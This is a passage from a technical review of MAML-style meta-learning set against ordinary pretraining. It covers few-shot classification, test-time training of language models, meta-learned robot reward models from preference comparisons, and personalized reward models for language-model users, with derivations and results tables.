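If meta-learning succeeds mostly because it learns good features, ordinary pretraining might supply them without an inner loop. Nichol and colleagues' expansion gives a reason to expect this, because it shows that several consecutive SGD steps on one task already include the agreement term. They therefore predicted that joint training followed by fine-tuning would remain a strong baseline.

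Results in the early comparisons depended heavily on how the pretrained network was used. On 1-shot MiniImagenet, the baselines mentioned earlier scored 28.86% with fine-tuning and 43.02% with a new classifier on fixed pretrained features. Raghu and colleagues got 39.7% from a network pretrained on all the training classes, using similarity to the support images. All three scores are below MAML's. Pretraining on the few-shot tasks themselves scored 26.5%, below the 32.9% from random, untrained features, because the arbitrary order of the classes gives the tasks conflicting labels.

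Papers from 2019 and 2020 then reported that keeping pretrained features fixed and training a new last layer beat many meta-learning methods. In *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) object that these comparisons mixed architectures. They compared pre-training and meta-learning on 21 benchmarks, using the same architecture and optimizer for both and training every model to convergence. They measured each benchmark's diversity as the average distance between its tasks, comparing tasks by which weights in a fixed network matter most for each.

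| Benchmarks | Pretraining better | MAML better | No clear difference | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.09, favoring pretraining |
| High diversity | 6 | 18 | 18 | 0.11, favoring MAML |

The counts are of individual comparisons, and the effects are in standard deviations of accuracy across tasks. The averages leave out comparisons with no clear difference. Even 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. One percentage point of accuracy usually corresponded to about 0.06 standard deviations, so both averages are less than two percentage points.

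Diversity cannot fully explain the results. Among the low-diversity benchmarks, pretraining won by more than a standard deviation on flowers, and MAML won by up to a standard deviation on aircraft. These differences nearly cancel in the average, so neither method wins overall, but the choice between them can matter a great deal for a particular problem.

The same experiments give indirect evidence on second-order terms, because they compare both first-order and full MAML with pretraining on nine of the low-diversity benchmarks. Full MAML did better than first-order MAML on seven of the nine, with either five or ten adaptation steps. Its average advantage was 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly four to five points of accuracy. The gains vary widely, but this indirect comparison suggests that Finn and colleagues' near-tie on MiniImagenet is not typical.

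### Models that learn from their input

Large language models complicate the question because they can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing any weights. This in-context learning handles many of the few-shot problems that motivated MAML. The only language-model test in the 2023 comparison used GPT-2, a small model, and found no significant difference between MAML and pretraining. MAML also remains harder to train and needs more memory.

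Recent work has used MAML-style training for a narrower purpose, to prepare a model for weight updates that it will make anyway. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a language model that keeps training on a text while reading it. Each document is in effect a task, and the inner loop takes gradient steps on predicting its next words. The method trains the initial weights for low loss with these updates included, and differentiates through the updates. If the initial weights were trained as if they would never change, the training loss would not match how the model is used. In a small demonstration with sequences of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss fell as the model read further, so the updates were storing useful context in the weights. The paper lists other problems that must be solved before the method suits large models and long texts.

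*Retrievable Gradients*, the 2026 method that prepares a model for a single gradient step on a passage, uses the same idea. In both cases the model has to absorb a body of text, and moving that information into the weights could avoid keeping all of it in the input. This is a plausible use for meta-learning, but it is not evidence that MAML beats a prompt when the task is five short examples.

The computational argument for dropping the second-order terms has also weakened. According to *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, modern software computes gradients of gradients with minimal overhead, and Kemaev and colleagues' rearranged calculation greatly reduces the memory required. When the inner loop is short, it is now often practical to run the full version on a small model and measure what the first-order version loses.

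## Adapting a robot's reward model from a few comparisons

In role A methods, MAML learns a starting point for a reward model instead of for an image classifier. The algorithm stays the same, but the tasks, examples and loss change.

| | Few-shot image classification | Few-shot preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Task | a set of classes | a reward function |
| Labelled example | an image and its class | two trajectory segments and the preferred one |
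| Model output | a score for each class | a reward for each step |
| Loss | cross-entropy over the classes | Bradley–Terry loss |
| Use of the adapted model | classifying new images | training an agent |

The last row makes the problem harder. 95% accuracy on new images is good for a classifier, but an agent trained on a reward model that gets 95% of comparisons right may still learn behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly. The agent's behaviour also changes as it trains, so late comparisons involve different behaviour from early ones.

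### The gradient and Hessian of one comparison

Suppose the reward is linear in some features, $r_w(s,a) = w \cdot \varphi(s,a)$. Add up the features over each segment, and let $d$ be the total for the preferred segment minus the total for the rejected one. The model gives the recorded answer the probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot d)$, and the Bradley–Terry loss is $L(w) = -\log \sigma(w \cdot d)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$, and the derivative of $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, so

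$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,d, \qquad \nabla^2 L = p(1-p)\,dd^\top .$$

A gradient step moves $w$ along $d$, by an amount proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong answer.

In an example with one feature, the support comparison has $d = 2$, and adaptation starts from $w = 0$ with $\alpha = 0.5$. Then $p = 0.5$, the gradient is −1, and the inner step gives $w' = 0.5$. The Hessian at the starting point is $0.25 \times 4 = 1$, so MAML's factor $1 - \alpha h$ is 0.5. On a query comparison with $d = 1$, the adapted model assigns probability 0.622 to the right answer, and the query gradient is −0.378. The hypergradient is $0.5 \times (-0.378) = -0.189$, and the first-order approximation is −0.378.

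The first-order gradient and the full hypergradient differ only in size when there is one feature, but with more features they can also point in different directions. For example, if the support comparison has $d = (2, 0)$ and the query comparison has $d = (1, 1)$, the first-order gradient is −0.378 for both features, while the full hypergradient is −0.189 for the first and −0.378 for the second. The full hypergradient puts relatively more of the outer update into the second feature, which the model cannot learn from this support comparison. In general, $K$ comparisons can change a linear reward in at most $K$ directions, and the adapted model keeps its starting values in all the others.

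The second-order correction becomes negligible when the model is confident about the support comparison. At $w = 3$ the model assigns probability 0.998 to the right answer, the Hessian falls to 0.01, and the factor is 0.995. The inner step is also tiny, because the model already fits the comparison. At $w = -3$ the model is equally confident but wrong. The Hessian is again 0.01, so the first-order approximation is accurate even though the inner step is large.

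A neural network adds a term. If $\Delta$ is the difference in total reward between the two segments, the Hessian becomes

$$p(1-p)\,\nabla\Delta\,\nabla\Delta^\top - (1-p)\,\nabla^2\Delta .$$

Both terms vanish when the model's prediction is confident and correct, but the second remains when the prediction is confident and wrong. So for a network, the second-order terms can matter for any comparison that the model doesn't already predict correctly with confidence.

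### Pretraining on ten robot chores

Hejna and Sadigh tested this approach on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated chores for a robot arm. They pretrained a reward model on ten chores, with 25 variations of each and 6,000 comparisons per variation. All 1.5 million labels came from the benchmark's true reward functions. Most of the segments came from noisy scripted expert policies, including experts for other variations and other chores, so the data contained both good and bad behaviour. The reward model was an ensemble of three small networks, and the outer loop learned both the starting weights and the inner step sizes.

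On a new chore, the agent trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses stored experience. Every 5,000 steps there is a feedback session:

1. Pick 8 to 20 pairs of segments on which the three reward networks disagree most, and get them labelled.
2. Reset the reward networks to their pretrained weights.
3. Adapt them to all the comparisons collected so far, until they fit 95% of them or have taken 40 gradient steps. If 40 steps are not enough, continue with the Adam optimizer.
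4. Score the agent's stored experience with the adapted reward and resume training the agent.

The main baseline was PEBBLE, a 2021 method that also combines SAC with an ensemble of reward networks but learns each task's reward from scratch. Hejna and Sadigh used one-twentieth as much feedback as PEBBLE on six tasks that were not in the pretraining set.

| New chore | Comparisons, pretrained reward | Comparisons, PEBBLE with full feedback |
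|---|---|---|
| Window Close, Door Close | 200 each | 4,000 each |
| Door Unlock, Button Press | 500 each | 10,000 each |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 |

With these small budgets, the agent reached a success rate near 100% on almost all the tasks. It matched an agent trained on the true reward on every task except Button Press. PEBBLE could not learn a useful policy from so few comparisons, and with its full feedback it performed about as well as the pretrained method. Halving the small budget again made almost no difference on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into.

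Across the six chores, the method saved about 93,000 comparisons, or some 15,500 per chore, but pretraining used 1.5 million labels. If people had to supply those labels, it would take almost 100 new chores to save as many comparisons. The method therefore makes most sense when the old tasks already have reward functions or working policies that can produce the labels. Hejna and Sadigh suggest, for example, treating behaviour from a task's own policy as preferable to behaviour from another task's policy. They did not test how much pretraining data the method needs.

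They also tested a variant called "Init", which starts from the same pretrained weights but, instead of resetting to them at each session, continues updating the current reward model with Adam. It generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method. They explain that the best reward model shifts as new kinds of behaviour enter the data, and that a reset lets all the comparisons shape the adaptation from the MAML-pretrained weights. But "Init" also replaces the learned inner steps with Adam, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in performance comes from leaving out the reset. On a simulated cheetah that had to run at a new speed, "Init" did about as well as the full method, with slightly worse final results under two of three feedback schedules. The full method needed only about 100 comparisons there, while PEBBLE performed much worse even with 1,000.

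### Human answers and a real arm

Labels computed from a true reward are always consistent, and they distinguish segments that look identical to a person. Hejna and Sadigh had difficulty when they replaced these artificial labels with human ones, because the reward networks often disagree on pairs of nearly identical segments, such as two arm movements with slightly different joint angles. The researchers let users skip such pairs, chose more of the pairs at random, and trained the agent for longer between sessions.

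One expert user gave 36 to 100 answers per policy on four tasks. Each task took between 22 minutes and an hour, including training time, with four policies running in parallel. On the two simple tasks, moving a point or a two-jointed arm to an unknown goal, the pretrained reward led the agent closer to the goal than PEBBLE did. PEBBLE could not solve Window Close. On the Meta-World tasks, the user also skipped fewer pairs and made fewer mistakes with the pretrained reward, probably because this reward directs the arm towards objects early on, so the segments differ visibly.

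PEBBLE made progress on Door Close, where the robot can close the door by slamming its arm into it. The pretrained reward instead encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh describe this as over-regularization, since the pretrained model ruled out a simpler, acceptable solution.

Four users, all familiar with robot learning, then trained the two-jointed arm with 48 comparisons per policy. The pretrained reward beat PEBBLE for every user, but its results declined when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. Because the users were few and skilled, and were judging a goal that the experimenters had set, the study provides little evidence about untrained people with preferences of their own.

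The real-world test used a Franka Panda arm. Hejna and Sadigh trained both the reward models and the policies in simulation, with 200 artificial comparisons for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block. The table shows the average final distance from the goal and the distance they defined as success.

| Task | Pretrained reward | PEBBLE | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
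| Reach, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Push block, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm | 5 cm |
| Push block, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm | 5 cm |

The pretrained reward did better on all four goals, but its average error was above the success threshold on each one. Some of that error comes from moving a policy from simulation to a real arm, which affects both methods.

Hejna and Sadigh also expect the method to fail on tasks very different from those in the pretraining set, where training a reward from scratch would probably work better. They did not measure how different a task must be for the method to fail. Their new tasks were fairly similar to the pretraining tasks, since a robot that has practised on windows, drawers and doors has seen most of the relevant movements.

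### How much of the gain comes from MAML

The published objective uses the same comparisons in both loops:

$$\min_\psi \sum_i L_{\text{pref}}\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{pref}}(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\big) .$$

If the two loops really share a batch, the outer loop measures how well the model fits comparisons it has just seen. In the example with one feature, the inner step lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.31 on the support comparison, but only to 0.47 on the query comparison. If the query comparison had pointed the other way, with $d = -1$, its loss would have risen to 0.97, and an outer loop that reused the support comparison would not have detected the increase. Sharing data between the loops badly hurt few-shot image classification in Franceschi and colleagues' experiment.

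The harm here may be much smaller. Hejna and Sadigh's settings list a support set and a query set of 32 comparisons each. If the program draws these as two random batches from a variation's 6,000 comparisons, they will rarely overlap, and the split exists in practice but is missing from the formula. Even then, both batches come from the same stored behaviour, so the outer loop never trains the reward model to adapt to an early agent's clumsy movements and then score a skilled agent's.

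Hejna and Sadigh did not compare MAML with ordinary pretraining on the same data, which is a larger gap in the evidence. PEBBLE uses no earlier tasks, and "Init" starts from MAML's weights, so the results show that data from related tasks help, but not that meta-learning is the best way to use them. Adaptation on a new task can also take 40 steps and then continue with Adam, while the objective uses a single step. The extra steps reduce the influence of the starting point.

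Some further evidence comes from a University of Michigan student project, *Comparison of Various Meta-Learning Paradigms in Few-Shot Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kapnadak, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The students could not run the original MAML code because some of its dependencies were out of date, so they generated data with the original scripts and wrote the rest themselves. They compared MAML, a variant of it with several inner steps, and Reptile, which uses no second derivatives. All three predicted preferences with similar accuracy, both in pretraining and after adaptation to new chores. This suggests that second-order terms matter little for preference accuracy on these chores. But the students trained no agents on the adapted rewards, so they replicated only the supervised half of the method, and they too had no ordinary pretraining baseline.

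### Learning rewards from demonstrations

An earlier application of MAML to rewards, *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2018), does include that baseline. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations instead of comparisons, and learns a starting point from which a few demonstrations of a new task are enough to infer its reward. The method assumes that a demonstrator produces each trajectory with probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$. With only two possible trajectories, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry model.

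With all trajectories possible, the inner loop becomes much more expensive. For a linear reward, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L = \mathbb{E}_\tau[\Phi(\tau)] - \Phi(\tau_{\text{demo}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the total of the features along a trajectory and the average is over the trajectories that the current reward makes likely. Each inner step therefore has to solve for the best policy under the current reward and count how often that policy visits each state. The outer loop then differentiates through this calculation. The Hessian is the covariance of $\Phi$ over the likely trajectories, which reduces to $p(1-p)dd^\top$ when there are only two. Comparisons thus avoid the planning step, which is a large practical advantage of preference-based MAML. The method of Xu and colleagues still belongs to role A, even though its inner loop solves for a policy along the way.

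Each task's demonstrations were split into separate sets for the inner and outer loops. In one test, the reward network took images of a simulated house as input, and the robot had to either walk to a target or fetch an object and carry it elsewhere. The table gives success rates on new tasks with five demonstrations each.

| Method | Fetch, familiar houses | Walk, familiar houses | Fetch, new houses | Walk, new houses |
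|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| Ordinary pretraining, then fine-tuning | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| Reward learned from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| MAML, before adaptation | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |
| MAML, after adaptation | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

Ordinary pretraining was worse than no pretraining. MAML helped most on the harder fetching tasks and made little difference to walking. Ordinary pretraining also hurt performance in a second test, a navigation game in which one object was the goal and the others were obstacles. An object can be a goal in one task and an obstacle in another, so a reward fitted to all the tasks together probably contains little that is useful for any one task. Learning from scratch caught up with MAML in that game at about 20 demonstrations.

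These results make it more plausible that MAML was important in Hejna and Sadigh's experiment, where opening a window and closing it also need nearly opposite rewards. But that experiment used a different loss and different data, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on robot preferences.

### Adapting the policy instead of the reward

Even with a good reward model, an agent has to learn the task by trial and error. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, avoid this by training one policy in advance for a whole family of tasks, using the true rewards. The policy takes as input a short vector $z$ that identifies the task, so on a new task, comparisons are needed only to find the right $z$.

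ANOLE adapts without gradient steps. It draws a pool of candidate vectors and uses a trained predictor to predict which of two trajectories would be preferred under each candidate. After each answer, it counts a contradiction against every candidate for which the prediction was wrong, and at the end it picks the candidate with the fewest contradictions. If the answers are always correct, a good strategy is binary search, where each question splits the remaining candidates in half.

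People make mistakes, though, and plain binary search would permanently discard the right candidate after one wrong answer. ANOLE therefore gives each candidate a weight. If there are $K$ questions in total and at most $K_E$ wrong answers, a candidate with $e$ contradictions after $k$ questions has weight

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{K_E - e} \binom{K-k}{\ell},$$

the number of ways in which the remaining answers could still be consistent with it. With ten questions and two allowed mistakes, every candidate starts at 56. After the first answer, the weight is 46 for a candidate that agrees and 10 for one that does not. The next question is the one that splits the total weight most evenly.

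Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on simulated robots that had to run in an unknown direction, at an unknown speed or to an unknown place. With ten comparisons, 20% of them wrong on average, ANOLE clearly beat plain binary search and random questions. Without errors, binary search did equally well. A human participant compared simple plots of the trajectories against an assigned direction and got 6.2% of the answers wrong. The results were better than with the simulated errors.

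ANOLE's ten answers are not comparable with the 200 to 2,500 artificial labels that Hejna and Sadigh needed, because the two methods solve different problems. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 tasks, which is enough when a task is a direction or a speed. ANOLE also assumes that the new task has the same physics as the training tasks, and it can only select behaviour that the policy has already learned, whereas a reward model can describe a chore that no existing policy performs.

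Hejna and Sadigh argue that adapting a policy should need more feedback than adapting a reward, because reinforcement learning is harder to optimize than supervised learning. ANOLE is a counterexample for simple families of tasks, since it does the reinforcement learning before adaptation. Their argument is better supported for varied chores. *Meta-World+* (2025), an updated version of the benchmark, tests policies trained with MAML and with RL², which adapts through a recurrent network's memory. Both performed only modestly when the test chores differed in kind from the training ones, even though they could observe the true reward.

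Newer policies adapt by taking the comparisons as input. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer on many tasks to choose actions from the current state and a record of preferences. The transformer then handles new tasks from the same distribution without changing its weights. On navigation and robot-control problems with artificial preferences, it performed nearly as well as similar models trained with full rewards. As with Hejna and Sadigh's method, most of the labelling moves from the new task to the pretraining tasks, and Dong and colleagues describe the total amount of labelling as comparable.

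### Keeping a prior reward intact

*FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) starts with a reward model for one task, such as closing a drawer, and adapts it using comparisons about style, such as approaching from the right. Fine-tuning the whole network on 200 comparisons produced a model that gave high rewards only in a small region of the state space, and an agent trained on it could fail to close the drawer. FLoRA avoids this by adapting the reward model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

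On a button-pressing task with 200 comparisons, the average return on the original task was 1,044 with FLoRA and 210 with full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on both the old and new comparisons gave 1,035, so forgetting can be avoided if the old data are still available. When a four-legged robot had to follow a person while staying on one side, FLoRA succeeded in 65% of runs and full fine-tuning in 10%.

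Marta and colleagues describe their fine-tuning baseline as similar to Hejna and Sadigh's approach, but it had no MAML pretraining, so its result isn't direct evidence against meta-learned rewards. The goals also differ, since a robot that switches to a new chore can forget the old reward without harm, while one that changes its style has to preserve it.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, leave the prior reward unchanged and learn only a correction:

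$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'_\psi\big(s, a, r^0(s,a)\big) .$$

The prior $r^0$ can be a rough formula, code written by a language model or a reward inferred from demonstrations, and the correction added to it is limited to between −1 and 1. On Button Press, fine-tuning a reward inferred from demonstrations stalled at 20% success, while keeping that reward fixed and adding a correction reached 100%. All versions of the method learned faster than PEBBLE in the Meta-World tests. The method requires no comparisons from earlier tasks, so it needs less data than MAML when someone can write down a roughly correct reward.

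### Fewer human comparisons, or none

Other recent methods replace human answers on the new task. *Preference VLM* (2025) combines human labels with labels from a vision-language model and matches PEBBLE on five Meta-World tasks with half as many human labels.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, object that Hejna and Sadigh's method needs large amounts of preference data in pretraining and still needs hundreds to thousands of comparisons on the new task. PrefO2O uses no comparisons from the new task. It learns a shared representation of the difference between two trajectories, matches pairs from the new task to similar labelled pairs from old tasks, and copies the labels across, giving less weight to doubtful matches. Separate input layers allow the tasks to involve different robots. In simulated manipulation and locomotion, it matched or beat methods that received human feedback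 on the new task. The approach depends on people wanting similar things across tasks, such as efficient movements and a stable grip, because it cannot learn a user's preference that the old labels don't reflect.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) takes shared data furthest, with a single reward model for many robots and tasks. The model is a four-billion-parameter vision-language model fine-tuned on over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. No human has to judge the training comparisons, which pair a successful attempt with a failed one, a video of the right task with a video of the wrong one, or a normal video with one that partly runs backwards. The model scores whichever task a written instruction specifies. In real-robot experiments, policies trained using the model had 2.4 to 4.5 times the success rate of the best alternative in each category.

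For ordinary chores, a general model like this removes much of the need to adapt a reward from comparisons, because a person can specify the task in a sentence. Comparisons are still useful for preferences that a person can recognize but not easily describe, and these preferences vary between people. Cai and colleagues apply MAML to that problem in language models.

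## Reward models for language models that adapt to new users and domains

Developers usually train a language model with one reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons. Suppose 70% of users always prefer the shorter of two answers and 30% always prefer the longer one. The fitted Bradley–Terry model scores the shorter answer log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher for everyone, so it mispredicts every comparison from the 30%. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues for user-specific models for this reason. Such models have to work with only a few comparisons per person, and also for people who arrive after training ends.

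### Meta Reward Modeling

Cai and colleagues call their method Meta Reward Modeling (MRM). Each user's reward is a weighted sum of $K$ base functions that all users share:

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^K w_k\, \phi_k(x,y) .$$

The base functions take as input an embedding, the list of numbers with which a pretrained reward model represents a prompt and a response. Each round of training has four steps:

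1. Draw a batch of users and split each one's comparisons into a support set (10%) and a query set (90%).
2. Start every user from the shared weights $w_0$ and take one gradient step on the support set, changing only the weights.
3. Compute the Bradley–Terry loss of each adapted reward on that user's query set.
4. Combine these losses, giving more weight to hard-to-fit users, and use the result to update both $w_0$ and the base functions.

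Adapting to a new user takes only step 2, using all the comparisons the user has given. Suppose one base function measures brevity and the other detail, and $w_0 = (0.5, 0.5)$. A new user picks an answer that is 1 point better on brevity and 1 point worse on detail. The two answers score equally under the starting weights, and a step of size 0.5 moves the weights to (0.75, 0.25). In another pair, the shorter answer is 1 point better on brevity and 1.5 points worse on detail. The starting weights give it a score 0.25 lower than the longer answer's, and the adapted weights give it a score 0.375 higher.

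The outer loop learns the initial weights $w_0$, as in MAML, and the base functions, which resemble the shared layers in hyper-representation. Cai and colleagues use $K = 2$, so the Hessian for the weights has only four entries, and there is little reason to use a first-order approximation.

Step 4 uses what they call the robust personalization objective. If $L_i$ is user $i$'s query loss, the outer loss is

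$$\sum_i \sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i - \tau}{\gamma}\right) L_i ,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that a fraction $\rho$ of the batch exceeds and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. The main experiments use two users per batch and $\rho = \gamma = 0.5$. If the two losses are 0.5 and 0.9 and the threshold is halfway between them, the users get weights of 0.40 and 0.60. Stronger emphasis backfired. In a test with eight users per batch, setting $\rho = 0.1$ gave lower overall accuracy than 0.5 and also lower accuracy for the worst-served users.

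### The gain on real users

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on two datasets that record who made each choice. PRISM contains conversations between people and language models. After filtering, it had 1,287 users with about six conversations each. Reddit TLDR contains pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The 40 annotators who had judged enough pairs to be included had about 3,750 each. Half the users took part in training and half were new. The researchers divided each user's data equally between training and testing, but for Reddit TLDR they limited the training part to 100 or 150 pairs for each training user and 50 for each new user. They repeated everything with 20 random splits.

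The table gives average accuracy over all users. VPL, GPO and LoRe are earlier personalized methods.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR, 100 pairs | Reddit TLDR, 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared Bradley–Terry model | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| MRM, older embeddings | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
| MRM, newer embeddings | 65.3% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

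MRM's best score on PRISM is 65.3%, against 64.4% for the shared model, but the two scores use different embeddings. Most of the other methods use embeddings from the first version of Skywork-Reward, an open reward model, while MRM's best scores use the second version. Without any further training, the second version scores 60.3% on PRISM and the first scores 59.5%. With the older embeddings, MRM leads the shared model by half a point on PRISM and by about one point on Reddit TLDR. Its lead over LoRe on Reddit TLDR is 0.5 to 0.7 points. The half-point lead on PRISM is probably real, since it is larger than the variation between splits, which is 0.2 to 0.3 points. But Cai and colleagues mark only the results with newer embeddings as statistically significant, and they don't report a shared model trained on those embeddings.

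Another experiment removed one component at a time and measured the results for new users. The full method's scores match those of the older embeddings on PRISM.

| Version | All new users | Worst-served 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Without the emphasis on hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| One network in place of the base functions | 63.8% | 37.2% |
| Without meta-learning (weights fitted separately for each user) | 63.1% | 36.1% |

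Meta-learning makes the largest difference, adding 1.8 points over fitting each user's weights separately. But separate fitting does worse than the shared model, which is not personalized and scores 64.2% on new users, so more than half of that gain only makes up the shortfall. Without the emphasis on hard users, MRM is just 0.3 points ahead of the shared model.

It isn't clear how much of the remaining gain comes from adapting to individuals. With a single base function, a user's weight only rescales the scores, so every user gets the same ranking unless the weight turns negative. Yet using two base functions instead of one improved results only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. The reported settings also include a single inner step with the Adam optimizer and a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, however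 large the gradient is. If the inner step works this way, it can reorder only responses whose scores were almost tied. However, accuracy for new users rose as they supplied more examples, which suggests that adaptation has some effect. The most useful missing test would evaluate the learned starting weights without adaptation.

The accuracy of 37.9% for the worst-served tenth of users is below the 50% expected from guessing, but it doesn't show that the model is bad at predicting the preferences of a particular group of people. These users are selected by their test scores, and PRISM has few test comparisons per person. If the model had a true accuracy of 65% for every user and each user had ten test comparisons, chance alone would put the bottom tenth at about 37%. Differences between methods are more informative, and MRM did best for the worst-served users on both datasets.

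Cai and colleagues tested how well these rewards predict preferences but did not train a language model on any of them, so it is unknown whether a gain of half a point would lead to noticeably better answers.

### Other ways to represent a user

LoRe (low-rank reward modeling) uses the same weighted sum of base functions as MRM, but learns each user's weights separately. It is low-rank because, in a table with a row of scores for each user, every row is a mixture of a few basic rows. Other methods find a user's reward without gradient steps. Variational preference learning (VPL) compresses a user's past choices into a short vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input. Group preference optimization (GPO) trains a transformer to predict a choice directly from the embeddings of earlier comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases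 for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines the two approaches, using an encoder to compute the weights on the base functions in one pass.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, personalize the language model itself. They put a user's comparisons in the prompt and train the model on held-out comparisons from the same user. The training builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In DPO, a response's reward is

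$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} ,$$

so the model raises a response's reward by making it more likely than it was under a reference model. This is meta-learning across users, but the "inner loop" consists of reading the prompt. Singh and colleagues generated over a million artificial preferences for training, because real ones are hard to collect at scale. In open-ended question answering, real people preferred the personalized answers to those of an unpersonalized model 70% of the time. This is more direct evidence of usefulness than preference accuracy, though it doesn't show whether gradient-based adaptation would do better or worse.

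*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) reran MRM and several competing methods on artificial users. In the two UF-P datasets, users differ in which quality of a response they care about. In PersonalLLM, each user is a different mixture of pretrained reward models. The table shows accuracy with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
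| One shared model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| GPO | 50.5% | 55.4% | 50.3% |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT, the paper's own method | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

On UF-P-2, MRM beats the shared model by almost 20 points, so it can adapt to individuals when their preferences really conflict. The tiny gain on PRISM may therefore be due as much to the data as to the method. Personalization can add little if most people in PRISM agree on most pairs, or if their disagreements are largely noise.

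The same paper explains why putting comparisons in the prompt works poorly. Wang and colleagues swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the prompt so that it described a user with the opposite taste, but only 14% of the previously correct predictions changed. The models did use the prompt, since including the comparisons raised training accuracy on UF-P-2 from 48% to 97%. They probably relied on shortcuts that don't help with new comparisons, such as recognizing users by the questions they had asked.

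Their alternative, P-TTT, writes each comparison into a user-specific copy of some of the model's weight matrices. Let $k^+$ and $k^-$ be the model's internal activity at the end of the chosen and the rejected response, and let $v$ be a direction derived from the weights that produce the final score. For one such matrix, the user's version is

$$W_u = W_0 + \eta\, v \sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-)^\top .$$

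A new response then scores higher if its internal activity resembles that of the responses the user chose. Each update is a gradient step on a loss that is linear in $W$, and training optimizes the model's predictions after these steps, so P-TTT is close to MAML in role A. Because the loss is linear, its Hessian $H$ in $W$ is zero and MAML's factor $I - \alpha H$ is the identity, so the first-order approximation gives the exact gradient for the starting matrix. Unlike a Bradley–Terry step, the update gives full weight even to comparisons the model already predicts correctly.

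For a single layer, swapping all the labels exactly reverses the change in the reward difference between two responses. In practice, 78% of the initially correct predictions changed. P-TTT also took a sixth to a tenth as long as fine-tuning for each user, because it adapts without backpropagation.

### How much a single step can learn

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove a limit on learning a reward from comparisons in the input. Their model is a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, and the true reward is linear with weights $w^\ast$. Let $d$ be the difference in features between two responses, and $z$ be 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise. The transformer summarizes a user by the average of $z\,d$, which with unlimited comparisons approaches

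$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\big[\tanh(\tfrac12\, d^\top w^\ast)\, d\big] .$$

It then multiplies this summary by a fixed matrix to estimate $w^\ast$. The tanh flattens out for strong preferences, so no fixed matrix can be right for every user. With one feature and $d = \pm 1$, a multiplier that is exact for a user with $w^\ast = 1$ gives an estimate of 1.96 for a user with $w^\ast = 3$. The predicted probability of the second user's preferred choice is then 88% instead of 95%, and more comparisons don't correct this error.

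One gradient step has the same limitation. For a linear reward, the gradient of the average Bradley–Terry loss at $w_0$ is

$$-\tfrac12\,\big(\hat\mu - \mu(w_0)\big) ,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the same average of $z\,d$ and $\mu(w_0)$ is the value it would have if $w_0$ were the true weights. A single MAML step therefore also estimates each user's weights by a fixed linear rule. Repeated steps escape the limit, because the step becomes zero only when the estimated weights reproduce the observed average, and with varied enough comparisons only the true weights do that.

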